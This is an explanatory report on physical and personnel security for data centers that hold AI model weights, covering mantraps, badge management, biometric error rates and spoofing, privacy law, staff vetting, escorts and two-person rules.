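The alternative to a mantrap is to rely on employees to close the door behind them and question anyone they don't recognize. AviationPros' *Access Control* describes a larger airport that regularly tested whether employees challenged strangers, using a program called "Bogus Bobs" in which management sent designated people to walk around the airport. Employees who challenged them properly received $25, and those who didn't got a written warning.

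Training without such tests may wear off. CREST (2017), a British center for research on security threats, describes experiments in which people posing as attackers asked employees for their office keys. Soon after an information campaign, 37% of the employees who had received it handed over their keys, compared with 59% of those who had not. The difference disappeared when more time passed between the campaign and the request. The experiments tested requests for keys rather than tailgating, but both situations require an employee to be willing to refuse a stranger.

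Employees should therefore be an additional safeguard at the innermost doors, where a mantrap can count the people entering. At ordinary doors, an alarm that sounds when the door stays open too long helps guards notice that someone is holding it. A tailgater who follows closely may still get in before the alarm sounds.

### Lent badges and leavers' badges

An employee may lend a badge to a colleague who forgot theirs, with no bad intent. Anti-passback doesn't prevent this if the owner stays outside, because the system records only one entry and one exit. A PIN helps only if the owner keeps it private. A guard who compares the badge photo with the person's face may notice the difference, and a biometric check tests whether the person is the badge's owner. NPSA notes that badge systems alone cannot stop an authorized person who deliberately helps someone else get in.

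A badge that still works after its owner has left is mainly an administrative failure. GAO found aviation companies that could not account for badges they should have collected from former employees. DOT OIG's *Controls Over Airport Identification Media* (2000) lists denying access immediately when a person's authority changes as an important requirement, and criticizes the FAA's inaction. The Transportation Security Administration, which later took over airport security, had no central control over some secure passes, and many of its former employees kept theirs long after leaving, according to American City & County's *Report Finds TSA Missteps In Program To Track Security Passes*.

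When someone leaves, canceling their badge record is more important than collecting the card, and the operator can do it at once if it knows that the person has left. Linking the badge database to payroll provides this information for direct employees. Contractors are harder to track because their own employer may forget to tell the data center. NPSA therefore recommends that the employer agree to report departures, and that contractors' badges work only for a fixed period.

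Badge expiry limits the damage when no one reports that a badge holder has left. If badges expire every 90 days and people leave at random times, an unreported badge keeps working for an average of 45 days after its holder leaves. Weekly expiry cuts the average to three and a half days, but someone has to renew each badge 52 times a year. An operator could use weekly expiry for the data hall and longer periods for the outer doors. Staff may still hold a door for a former colleague, so the hall also needs a mantrap.

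## Biometric checks at the door

A biometric scanner compares a person's body with an earlier record, so it can refuse someone using a borrowed or stolen badge. But two scans of the same finger or eye are never identical, because people press with different force, blink or stand at a different angle. The operator must decide how much difference to tolerate, and any choice will let in some strangers or turn away some staff.

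### From enrollment to threshold

The process starts with enrollment, when staff check a new technician's identity and scan a finger, an eye or another body feature. Software reduces the scan to a template, a set of numbers that describes details such as where fingerprint ridges end or fork. The operator stores the template in a database or on the technician's badge.

At the door, the scanner makes a new template, and the software calculates a similarity score, s, between the two. The lock opens if s reaches a threshold, t, which the operator has set. There are two possible errors:

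False accept rate = P(s ≥ t) when the scan comes from someone else

False reject rate = P(s < t) when the scan comes from the right person

Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second. Suppose that strangers score 30 on average and the right people score 80, and that both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. At a door with 600 entries a day, the choice of threshold has these effects:

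| Threshold | False accept rate | False reject rate | Staff turned away per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 0.13% | About 1 |
| 55 | 0.62% | 0.62% | About 4 |
| 60 | 0.13% | 2.3% | About 14 |
| 65 | 0.02% | 6.7% | About 40 |

According to *UFC 4-021-02NF*, a false reject is inconvenient but does not compromise security, while a false accept is the most critical result. That favors a high match threshold. But the 40 people turned away each day still need to get in, and if the operator lets them in by an easier route, an intruder can use it too.

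Allowing three independent attempts at a threshold of 60 also raises a stranger's chance of getting in from 0.13% to 0.4%. Testers usually measure the false accept rate with strangers who do not try to deceive the scanner, so it does not predict how often a prepared attacker will succeed.

### Checking one identity or searching a list

In a one-to-one check, the technician first presents a badge, and the software compares the scan only with the badge owner's template. A one-to-many search uses no badge, so the software looks for a match among everyone enrolled. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) therefore treats the false positive rate of a search as depending on both the threshold and the number of people enrolled.

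If the comparisons are independent, a stranger's chance of matching at least one of N people is:

1 − (1 − f)^N

If a single comparison has a false accept rate of one in 10,000, the chance that the system falsely matches an unauthorized person to someone on the list is 0.5% with 50 people on it, 4.9% with 500 and 39% with 5,000. To keep that chance at one in 10,000 with 500 people, the operator would need a single-comparison rate of one in five million. That would require a stricter match threshold, which would turn away more staff.

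Real comparisons are not fully independent, and some search software adjusts its scores to the size of the list, so the growth may be slower. A data center's list is also much shorter than the lists of up to 12 million people that NIST uses to test face recognition. But even with better software, a one-to-one check has the advantage that an intruder needs a particular person's badge and has to pass as that person. In a search, the intruder only has to resemble someone on the list.

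### How the types compare

| Type | What the scanner records | A difficulty at the door |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Pattern of ridges on one or more fingers | Worn, wet or dirty skin; gloves |
| Hand geometry | Length, width and thickness of the fingers and hand | Many people have similar hands |
| Face | Shape and appearance of the face | Lighting, angle, masks |
| Iris | Texture of the colored ring around the pupil | Blinking, looking away |
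| Palm vein | Pattern of veins under the skin, in infrared light | Hand position; few independent tests |

Google uses iris scanners in many of its mantraps, according to the trade publication *Gerencia de Edificios*, and Los Alamos uses hand scans. *Automatic Access Control Systems*, published by CPNI (the predecessor of the UK's NPSA), lists palm vein among the biometrics in use and advises combining two factors where a site needs more security.

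The best current figures come from NIST, which runs companies' matching software on large sets of stored images. Because these tests leave out the scanner and the door, they are good for comparing software but give only a rough idea of how a complete entrance will perform.

Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale in latest NIST* reports that Idemia Public Security's fingerprint software missed 0.03% of the people it should have found, at a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower. The test used 1.6 million images of left and right index fingers. Results improve when the software can compare all ten fingers. Dermalog, another vendor, had no misses at the same false positive limit, according to Biometric Update's *ROC tops NIST fingerprint identification benchmark*. A door reader that scans one finger has less data to compare.

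One-to-one fingerprint checks are closer to what happens at a door. Biometric Update's *Dermalog releases results of NIST FRIF evaluation* gives Dermalog's false reject rate as "0.0040 percent", or one person in 25,000, at a false accept rate of one in 10,000. NIST normally reports such rates as fractions, so the true figure may be 0.4 percent, or one person in 250.

Even face recognition software that is far from the best now makes few errors. An algorithm from the company Iris ID ranked 112th among more than 350 in NIST's one-to-one test, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. On border photographs, it wrongly rejected 1.08% of people at a false accept rate of one in a million. At 600 entries a day, six or seven people would have to try again.

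Neurotechnology's iris recognition software had a miss rate of 1.07% with one eye and 0.33% with two in 2023, at a false positive rate of 1%, according to Biometric Update's *As iris biometrics takes on greater prominence, Neurotechnology touts NIST results*. In a 2018 NIST test, the best software had a miss rate of 0.67% with two eyes. That test allowed only one false positive in 1,000 searches and enrolled fewer people, so the difference between the two results is not a measure of progress. Neurotechnology led every category of the iris test in May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Neurotechnology takes top spot in NIST iris recognition evaluation*, but readers cannot infer its error rate from the ranking.

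Using both eyes instead of one would cut the iris scan miss rate from 1.07% to about 0.01% if the two eyes failed independently, but the actual rate was roughly 30 times higher. NIST's *IREX 10*, an ongoing iris recognition test, explains that the camera takes both images at nearly the same instant, so one blink or movement spoils both. Removing the worst 1% of searches reduces misses by almost 20%. A door scanner can do something similar by rejecting a poor image and asking the person to look again.

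Hand geometry is much less distinctive. In a 1991 Sandia test, *A Performance Evaluation of Biometric Identification Devices*, Holmes, Wright and Maxwell found that a hand reader's false-accept and false-reject rates were equal at about 0.2%. At that rate, a stranger whose hand was compared with the records of 500 people would have a 63% chance of matching at least one. Hand readers therefore need a badge or PIN to identify the person first.

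Fujitsu, which makes palm vein readers, has claimed a false accept rate of 0.00008% and a false reject rate of 0.01%, but NIST's current series has no equivalent test for vein readers.

Good fingerprint, face and iris systems are all accurate enough for one-to-one checks of a few hundred staff that differences in error rates should rarely decide the purchase. Working conditions and resistance to copying matter more. A technician can use an iris or face scanner without taking off their gloves. People leave fingerprints on objects and show their faces in public, but palm veins are harder to record without the owner's knowledge.

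### The error limits in US defense rules

The US Department of Defense has set numerical limits for automated doors to rooms that hold classified information. Its manual, which the Department of the Air Force issued with additions as *DoDM5200.01V3_AFMAN16-1404V3* (2022), gives three levels, each allowing three attempts.

| Level | What the person presents | Chance of admitting an authorized person | Chance of admitting an unauthorized person |
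|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Magnetic stripe card | 95% | Less than 5% |
| 2 | Card and PIN | 97% | Less than 1% |
| 3 | Card, PIN and biometric | 97% | Less than 0.5% |

The limits are loose by current standards. A system at Level 3 may turn away 3% of authorized people after three attempts, or 18 at a door with 600 entries a day.

The manual also does not specify what the unauthorized person already has. Someone with a stolen card who guesses a random four-digit PIN has a 0.03% chance of getting it right in three attempts, which meets the Level 3 limit without any biometric check. The test measures the scanner's accuracy only if the impostor has both a valid card and its PIN. The scanner then has to keep false accepts below about one in 600 per attempt, which good face software can do easily.

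Biometrics are optional. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence's *Clarification of Automated Entry Control System Minimum Requirements* (2013) calls the listed technologies "potential capabilities" that are "not presently required", and the Air Force edition also calls them optional.

The manual is still in force, but the Air Force edition reflects Change 3, from July 2020, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Issuances* lists a Change 4 from January 2025. Anyone using the numerical limits should check them against the newer text.

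The department's December 2025 inspection checklist, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Vault/Secure Room Storage Standards* (2025), requires a PIN or biometric as well as the card at unwatched entrances. It does not check error rates, so a door could pass inspection without anyone measuring how often it admits the wrong person.

The checklist also requires at least one cleared person to be in the room continuously when an automated system replaces visual control. Outside working hours, staff must secure the door with an approved combination lock. A data hall that is often empty behind a biometric scanner would not meet these rules, however accurate the scanner.

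### Presentation attacks

In a presentation attack, someone shows the scanner a copy of another person's body feature, such as an artificial finger, a printed or displayed face, a mask or a patterned contact lens. A more accurate matcher does not necessarily help, because a good copy resembles the real person.

Liveness checks test for signs that the biometric feature belongs to a living person at the scanner. A fingerprint reader may measure how skin conducts electricity or scatters light below its surface. An iris scanner may check for reflections from a real eye or changes in pupil size, and a face scanner may measure depth or infrared reflection. Some systems require the user to move, which makes a still image less useful to an impostor but slows the queue.

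The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 specifies how to test and report such checks. It uses three main measures:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the check wrongly classifies as genuine. Testers report it separately for each kind of imitation, because a good average can hide a kind that nearly always works.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the check wrongly classifies as attacks.
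- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of attacks that get through the complete system, which means passing the liveness check and also matching the victim's template.

If a liveness check misses 10% of copies and half of those match the victim, the IAPAR is 5%. Lowering the liveness threshold, like lowering the matching threshold, would inconvenience fewer staff but admit more copies.

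ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not set a pass mark, so a vendor's statement that a laboratory tested its product to the standard means little without the error rates, the kinds of imitation tried and the number of attempts. Even if all 150 attempts with one kind of imitation fail, the true success rate for that kind could still be as high as 2%, at 95% confidence. The result covers only the kinds of imitation that the laboratory tried.

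Matsumoto and colleagues (2002) tested 11 early fingerprint readers with artificial fingers, and each accepted them in about two-thirds of attempts or more. In 2018, Krissler and Albrecht showed at the Chaos Communication Congress, a German hacker conference, that an imitation hand could fool commercial vein readers.

In a competition to detect five kinds of attack on iris recognition, the best entry wrongly accepted 59.1% of attacks, weighted across the five kinds, while rejecting only 0.46% of genuine eyes (Das, McGrath, Fang and colleagues, 2020). A stricter setting might have caught more attacks but rejected more genuine eyes. In 2023, NIST published a test of 82 algorithms for detecting attacks on face recognition in ordinary images. Some detected two or three kinds of attack well, but none detected them all.

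These results are three to 24 years old and do not measure how well a scanner bought today performs. The NIST test also excluded special hardware such as depth sensors. But the results show why an operator should ask for test results on the exact scanner it plans to install and should not use an unattended scanner as the only check. A guard at the entrance can notice someone holding up an object, and requiring a badge and PIN gives an attacker two more things to obtain.

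### Failures around the scanner

If staff enroll an impostor under an employee's name, the impostor can then pass the scanner every day without fooling it. To reduce this risk, the operator can have two people check identity documents at enrollment. It can also compare each new template with all the existing ones, which may reveal someone enrolled under two names.

The fallback for people who can't pass the scanner is another weak point. Some people cannot use a particular scanner because of an injury or worn skin, and others occasionally fail the check. If a shared code lets them in, anyone who learns the code can avoid the biometric check. Raising the match threshold makes this worse because it rejects more staff, who then use the code where others can see them enter it. A better fallback is a guard who compares the person with a photo and records the exception.

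Stolen templates are a lasting problem because people cannot replace their fingers or eyes. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management, which held background investigation records, disclosed that hackers had stolen the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. Many of these people had worked for the government or applied for security clearances, so some could be useful targets at a sensitive site.

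To open a door with a stolen template, a thief still has to make a usable copy from it or feed the data into the system behind the sensor. Encryption makes a stolen template less useful, and some systems transform each template with a secret value that the operator can change after a breach. Storing the template only on the employee's badge avoids a central database, but the system must then check that nobody has altered the badge.

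Scanner software can have flaws too. In 2024, the security company Kaspersky reported 24 vulnerabilities in a biometric terminal made by ZKTeco, including some that could let an attacker bypass the check or expose stored data. If a terminal on the outer wall both decides who gets in and controls the lock, an attacker can exploit a flaw in it to open the door.

iTeh Standards' *Biometric authentication for critical infrastructure access control* describes a European specification with a safer layout. Only the sensor is outside the secured area, while enrollment, template storage and comparison take place on a server inside. The operator still has to protect the connection between them. The Air Force edition requires tamper-resistant enclosures for outside devices and line supervision, which detects interference with the cable.

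### Privacy law

Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act applies to private companies that collect fingerprints, iris scans or scans of hand or face geometry. A company must publish a retention policy and, before collecting the data, tell people why it is doing so and get a written release. An employer may make the release a condition of employment. The company must destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

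The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that people can sue without proving any harm beyond the violation itself. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In a 2023 case against the restaurant chain White Castle, the court ruled that every scan could count as a separate violation. White Castle objected that its liability could exceed $17 billion.

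The legislature changed this in 2024, limiting each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method. For a data center with 500 badge holders who each scan twice a day for 250 days, the change cuts a year's possible negligence damages from $250 million to $500,000.

Hiring a contractor to run biometric scanners may not protect an operator from liability. Truck drivers sued the railroad BNSF over fingerprint scans at the gates of its Illinois yards. BNSF argued that a contractor ran the equipment, but in 2022 a jury found the railroad liable, and the court awarded $228 million. The judge later ordered a new trial on damages, and BNSF settled for $75 million. A colocation tenant and its landlord should therefore agree in writing on who collects the releases and who deletes the templates.

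### Differences in error between groups

A scanner's average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) at NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms. In one-to-one checks, many had false positive rates 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. Rates were also generally higher for women than for men. The differences were much smaller in some of the most accurate algorithms.

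A high false accept rate for one group makes it easier for an intruder to pass as a member of that group. If the rate is one in a million for most staff but 100 times higher for one group, an intruder who resembles people in that group has a one in 10,000 chance of being accepted with one of their badges. A high false reject rate repeatedly delays authorized employees and may draw a guard's suspicion to them.

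Vendors reply that newer software has reduced the problem. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) claims a "top tier" result for fairness in false positives in NIST's latest face search test. A high ranking is encouraging, but an operator needs the error rate for each group at the threshold it will use. It can then set the threshold based on the group with the most false accepts, tolerate more rejections overall and give everyone the same guarded fallback.

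## Vetting, escorts and two-person rules

A biometric scanner can confirm a technician's identity, but not whether the technician is trustworthy. Operators try to establish that by vetting people, which means investigating them before giving them access. Anyone who hasn't passed vetting enters with an escort, and at the strictest sites even people who have passed may not enter alone.

### Commercial checks and government clearances

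A commercial background check is mostly a search of records. With the applicant's consent, a screening company confirms their identity, education and past jobs, and looks for criminal convictions. This can expose a forged degree or a theft conviction, but is much less likely to expose someone with a clean record who owes money to criminals or works for a foreign intelligence service.

A US security clearance involves more steps, which a 2026 RAND reference sheet lists as a questionnaire, a background investigation, interviews and a formal decision. The questionnaire for national security posts, the SF-86, covers foreign contacts, travel, debts and drug use, and lying on it is a federal crime. Officials judge the answers against common guidelines and keep checking people after they are cleared, a practice that *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) calls continuous vetting. The government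 can also search its own intelligence files, which a private company cannot do.

Private companies can check employees against federal records without obtaining a security clearance for each one, as US nuclear power plants show. Private companies run most of these plants, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires them to authorize each person's access and to check the criminal history of anyone who may enter unescorted. For this check, the operators send fingerprints to the FBI through the regulator.

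All vetting makes errors. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 would betray the site, and the process rejects 80% of such people and 5% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 applicants, it would reject about 51, about 50 of them honest. Roughly one in 4,700 of those who pass would still betray the site. This is almost a fivefold reduction in risk per person, but it depends on the assumed 80% rejection rate, which would be lower for trained agents who prepare for the checks.

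### The SL5 draft's five levels

Thiergart and colleagues replace government clearances with five Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. The operator assigns each job a level based on its access to the protected models and security-critical equipment, and reviews the level each year.

At every level, people fill in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modeled on the government's. The company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use. The requirements then grow with the level:

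| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Periodic criminal checks, account audits, a standard nondisclosure agreement and an acknowledgment of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the person and their references, notice of travel and an acknowledgment of dual authorization |
| SenL-5 | Special procedures for custodians of the weights, intensive monitoring of their work on restricted systems and restrictions after they leave |

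The company rescreens people at intervals that fall from 18 months at SenL-1 to 13 months at SenL-5. It also rescreens them when they move to a higher level or when monitoring raises a concern. If a person starts working for an attacker at a random moment, the next scheduled screening is on average nine months away at SenL-1 and six and a half months away at SenL-5. Either delay is long enough to steal a copy of the weights, so catching such a person depends more on monitoring between screenings.

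The draft therefore also requires an insider threat program that brings together security, legal and human resources staff and can suspend a person's access. Human resources staff belong in the program because some insider crimes follow visible trouble at work that a door log would not show, such as lasting resentment or conflicts with colleagues.

Only SenL-5 holders may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and Red Zones include both the data hall and any remote office on the protected network. An operator with 50 SenL-5 custodians in the data hall and 300 researchers in such an office must either escort the researchers constantly or clear them to SenL-5. If each person has a one in 1,000 chance of being compromised, independently of the others, clearing all the researchers raises the chance of at least one compromised SenL-5 holder from 4.9% to about 30%. The operator could avoid this by keeping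 most researchers off the protected network, though this would make their work somewhat harder.

### Whether private vetting is enough

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that their scheme is sufficient. They call private vetting "inherently limited" and list as an open question whether SL5 needs government help, which could come through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. They also leave open how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard and how much monitoring is feasible under the strict privacy laws of California and Illinois.

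The hardest agent to catch is one whose application is genuine, who may have a real degree, good references and no criminal record. RAND describes how a capable state can train people before they apply for sensitive jobs. Since employers look for similar qualifications, the state can use the same candidates against many companies. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) accepts thorough vetting as evidence that a developer is safer, but warns that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk from foreign agents.

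Other insiders pass vetting honestly and change later. RAND points out that recruiters need not reveal whom they work for. They can pose as supporters of openness to an employee who worries about secrecy, or pay someone to try a "demo product". Recruiters can also create leverage by asking for a small improper favor and then threatening to report it.

Government clearances don't stop every insider either. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside US intelligence for well over a decade, and Robert Hanssen did severe damage from inside the FBI. These cases don't establish how often clearances fail, because nobody knows how many spies the process kept out or how many remain undiscovered.

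The disclosure forms are worth stealing. According to RAND, the hackers who took fingerprints from the US Office of Personnel Management also stole tens of millions of SF-86 records, using a subcontractor's credential. Someone trying to recruit an insider could use a Private SF-86 archive to find custodians with debts or relatives abroad. The company should keep the archive apart from ordinary personnel files and delete records it no longer needs.

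*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that the government sponsor clearances for AI company staff and share intelligence about insider threats, and that companies build their own clearance-like systems. Sponsorship matters because a company can't apply for clearances just to protect trade secrets. The government grants clearances to people who need classified information, and normally only to US citizens.

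Many AI researchers are foreign nationals. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues against both barring them and ignoring the risk. It recommends technology control plans, which companies in other industries use to manage foreign employees' access to export-controlled technology. For data hall technicians, the nuclear industry's arrangement may fit better than clearances, because it gives private operators federal records on anyone who needs unescorted access. Adopting that arrangement for AI data centers would probably take a new law.

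### Who escorts whom

An escort is an authorized person who accompanies someone who isn't allowed to enter alone. Cloud companies that sell to the US government must already escort visitors. Cloudaware's *PE-3 Physical Access Control (L)(M)(H)* reprints the FedRAMP rule, which requires escorts "in all circumstances" inside the restricted area that houses the system.

The SL5 draft also applies the escort rule to the company's own staff. Everyone below SenL-5, including SenL-4 employees and vendors' engineers, needs a continuous SenL-5 escort, and the operator must log everything they do. Two authorized people must also be present at all times. On a strict reading, one vendor needs two SenL-5 holders, since the vendor does not count as authorized.

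RAND's stricter SL4 measures bar third parties from the protected machines altogether. Similarly, SLAC, a US physics laboratory, bars people without the required training from radiological areas, even with an escort (*Escorted Access Authorization Procedures*, 2017). SLAC's rule is meant for safety, but the reasoning also applies to servers that store model weights, because an escort may see a harmful act and be unable to undo it.

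Sites should decide in advance who needs an escort, so that guards don't have to decide at the door. New Zealand's GCSB, an intelligence agency that sets security rules for the government, describes a list of people approved for unescorted access. Sandia National Laboratories requires an approved plan that names the locations, hosts and escorts before an uncleared foreign national visits.

The number of visitors per escort also matters. US rules for nuclear power plants allow each escort up to ten visitors in the protected area and five in vital areas, which contain equipment essential to safety, but only if the escort can observe and control everyone in the group. The SL5 draft does not specify a ratio.

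Five visitors per escort would be too many in most data halls. Racks block the view, so an escort cannot watch two visitors on opposite sides of a row. An escort at the end of the aisle can see a technician's back but not their hands. One escort per visitor is a sensible starting point, or one per rack if several people are working on the same machine.

The escort also has to understand the work. The Joint Air Force-Army-Navy's *Physical Security Standards for Special Access Program Facilities* (2004) requires escorts to know the facility's security procedures. The nuclear rules also require them to know what the visitor is authorized to do. A guard without technical training may watch a vendor replace a network card and not realize that it is the wrong card, or that the vendor has also changed a setting.

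A detailed work order makes up for some of this. It can list the rack, the part's serial number, the ports involved and each step, and the escort can stop any work that isn't on it. A technician who took no part in the repair can check the machine before it rejoins the network. If someone finds an implant months later, the log should show who worked on that rack, who escorted them and which parts went in and out.

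These rules are hardest to follow when equipment is being installed in a new hall. If 20 vendor engineers are working at 20 racks, one-to-one escorting takes 20 SenL-5 holders, or 40 if each engineer needs two escorts. The operator can avoid this by finishing the installation before any protected information enters the hall. The operator would then have to inspect the equipment thoroughly, because no SenL-5 holder would have watched the work closely.

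Emergency crews are an exception. Both the 2004 standards and the Department of Defense's *DoD Special Access Program (SAP) Security Manual* (2015) admit them regardless of clearance and have staff escort them "to the degree practical". Officials then debrief the crew, reminding them of their duty to keep secret anything they saw. Debriefing helps if a paramedic has read a document, but it would not reveal a device that an impostor left in a rack, so a data center should also inspect the machines that the crew passed.

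### From nuclear weapons to special access programs

The US military uses two-person rules to keep anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon. *Two-Person Rule*, a US Army course text, requires at least two authorized people during any operation that gives access to nuclear or chemical weapons. Both must know the safety and security requirements and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized step in the task. By this standard, a server technician and a guard who doesn't understand servers are not a valid pair.

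Cryptographic keys need similar protection because, like model weights, they can be copied without the owner noticing. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold key material to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s and went undetected until 1985. The military then tightened its handling of top secret keys by storing them in containers with two locks and barring anyone from knowing both combinations.

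Special access programs, which have stricter rules than other classified programs, once required two people in their facilities by default. The 2004 JAFAN 6/9 standards ended that requirement and allowed one person to staff a facility. They kept the existing rules for moving classified material, which could still require two people.

JAFAN 6/9 does not explain the change. One possible reason is consistency, since its foreword says none of its measures exceeds the standards for SCI facilities. Another is cost, because the old rule required a second person even when one could do the work.

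The Air Force's *Special Access Program (SAP) Security Manual (Physical Security)* (2015) records that the Air Force stopped using JAFAN 6/9 when it adopted Volume 3 of the Department of Defense manual. Volume 3, last amended in December 2020, defines two-person integrity as having at least two "indoctrinated" people (those formally briefed into the program) in the facility at all times. Only the director of the responsible special access program office, or someone the director designates, can authorize it, and the facility must then write it into its procedures.

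The Department of Defense's newer *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) has headings for access controls, visitor escorts and entry inspections, but none for two-person integrity. The rule may still appear under another heading, so anyone who relies on Volume 3 should check the 2025 text.

The SL5 draft thus requires AI companies to follow a two-person rule that the Pentagon made optional for some of its most sensitive programs. One argument for this is that the Pentagon can leave a person alone because it has investigated them with powers that a company lacks. Thiergart and colleagues similarly argue that the limits of private vetting make it especially important to require two people to approve sensitive commands. A second argument for the rule is that a server holds far more information than a person could read or photograph during a shift alone. But the Pentagon's experience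 suggests that a permanent two-person rule is burdensome enough for organizations to abandon it.

### Being present and approving a command

Two-person integrity concerns who is in the room. It is easy to confuse with dual authorization because the NIST catalog also calls the latter "two-person control". Under dual authorization, a computer carries out a sensitive command only after two people have approved it.

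A two-person rule for the data hall and dual authorization for administrator commands protect against different attacks. Requiring two people in the hall can stop one of them from removing a drive, but not an administrator in another building from copying the weights over the network. Dual authorization can block the administrator's command but not the theft of the drive, so an operator that has only one of these controls leaves the other route open to a single person.

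Under the two-person rule for nuclear missile crews, two officers are on duty in the launch center, and both must turn keys at the same time to launch. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

The SL5 draft requires dual authorization for sensitive operations on protected models and the keys that secure them. If the operation involves weights, at least one of the two people must be a SenL-5 custodian. The software can enforce dual authorization with split knowledge, where each person holds part of a key and neither part works alone. This is stronger than a written rule because an administrator in a hurry cannot skip it.

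Two-person approval fails if the second person approves everything without reading it. The system should therefore show both people exactly what a command will do, and someone should occasionally check whether approvers reject bad requests. NIST also suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

### The arithmetic of a pair

Suppose 50 people may enter the hall, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being compromised. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one is compromised is:

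1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%

The probability that exactly one is compromised is 50 × 0.001 × 0.999^49, or about 4.8%. Subtracting this from the unrounded probability that at least one is compromised leaves about 0.12% for two or more. If an attack needs two compromised people, the pair rule makes the site about 40 times less likely to have enough of them.

That figure depends on two weak assumptions. The first is that people are compromised independently. Walker recruited his brother, his son and a friend from the Navy. In 2014, the Air Force found that 92 missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base, about half of its launch crews, had cheated on a proficiency test or known about the cheating. This shows that misconduct can spread among people who have passed the same vetting and work together, although the case didn't involve espionage.

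If a compromised person recruits a colleague one time in ten, the chance that at least two team members are compromised rises from 0.12% to about 0.6%. A foreign intelligence service that targets the whole team could raise it further.

The other assumption is that an honest partner always notices and stops the attack. But an insider may pass off an unauthorized step as part of the repair, or the partner may be looking elsewhere. If an honest partner misses the attack three times in ten, it succeeds in 30% of the cases where the staff includes only one insider. The overall chance of a successful attack is then about 0.3 × 4.8% + 0.12%, or 1.5%. This is less than a third of the 4.9% without a partner, but nearly 13 times the 0.12% with a partner who never misses an attack. The partner's attention therefore matters more than the small chance that the staff includes two insiders.

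Giving the partner a role in the work can make them more attentive. One person reads out each step and checks the part number while the other does the work, and they swap roles regularly. The partner also needs a silent alarm within reach and must be able to stop the work without being punished if their suspicion turns out to be wrong.

Random pairing makes collusion harder because two corrupt colleagues can't choose to work together, but it only delays them. A team of ten has 45 possible pairs. If the operator picks one at random for each of three daily shifts, two particular people will work together every 15 days on average. In a group of 50, with 1,225 possible pairs, the average is more than a year. However, a larger group is also more likely to include two corrupt people.

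### Lapses and how to measure them

In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator privileges, took large numbers of secret files from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The agency then announced a two-person rule for its system administrators and introduced two-person access controls for its data centers and machine rooms. In 2016, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had deployed the controls but did not consistently secure its server racks. In 2018, the NSA's own inspector general reported that the agency had not properly implemented two-person access in data centers and equipment rooms.

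These findings are unusually relevant because they concern server rooms at an organization with strong reasons to follow the two-person rule. They do not show how often people worked alone or whether anyone took advantage of being alone.

Two people can also be on duty with only one of them alert. In October 2013, the Associated Press reported that the Air Force had twice that year punished missile officers for leaving a launch center's blast door open while one of the two people on duty was asleep. Crew members were allowed to take turns sleeping during their long shifts, but only with the door closed.

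A data center can automatically measure part of its compliance with the two-person rule if everyone badges in and out. If people were in the hall for 3,000 hours in a year and the records show someone alone for six of them, the compliance rate is 99.8%. The badge system can also enforce the rule by raising an alarm when only one person remains. Escorted visitors must not count toward the two.

To test whether two people working as a pair pay attention to each other, the operator can ask one to do something unauthorized but harmless and see whether the other reports it. Badge records do not measure this. As with sensors, demonstrating a high detection rate takes many tests. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers report how they vet people for high-risk roles and any cases of staff disregarding security protocols. Including the test results would make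 such a report more informative.

### Staffing, repairs and the cost of waiting

A post staffed around the clock needs 8,760 hours of cover a year. After leave, illness and training, one employee works perhaps 1,750 hours, so keeping one person at the post takes about five employees and keeping two there takes about ten. At an assumed $200,000 a year per employee, the second person adds about $1 million a year to the cost of each post.

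That is little compared with the price of the hardware, since the 32,000 accelerators in the earlier example of a large hall would cost nearly $1 billion at an assumed $30,000 each. Finding ten people who are skilled and suitable for SenL-5 may be harder than paying them.

The stronger objection is that two-person rules slow repairs. A technician on site who could start work at once alone has to wait until a second person is free, and a vendor's engineer may have to wait for two SenL-5 escorts. If the fault has stopped a training run, thousands of accelerators sit idle during the wait. Renting 32,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each costs $64,000 an hour, so a 15-minute wait wastes $16,000. One such wait every hour would waste about $140 million a year, far more than the second person's pay.

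Most repairs do not have to be that urgent. If the hall has spare servers, software can move the work to one of them and restart the run from its last saved state, and the broken server can wait for the daily repair round. If one of the hall's 4,000 servers fails every hour and a pair repairs the broken ones once a day, an average of about 12 servers, or 0.3%, are out of service. Just before the daily round, the number reaches 24, or 0.6%.

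Batching also reduces staffing. If each repair takes 20 minutes, a day's 24 repairs take eight hours, or one shift. Covering that shift every day takes three or four people instead of ten. The hall is then empty for the other 16 hours, so any movement in it is a reason to send guards.

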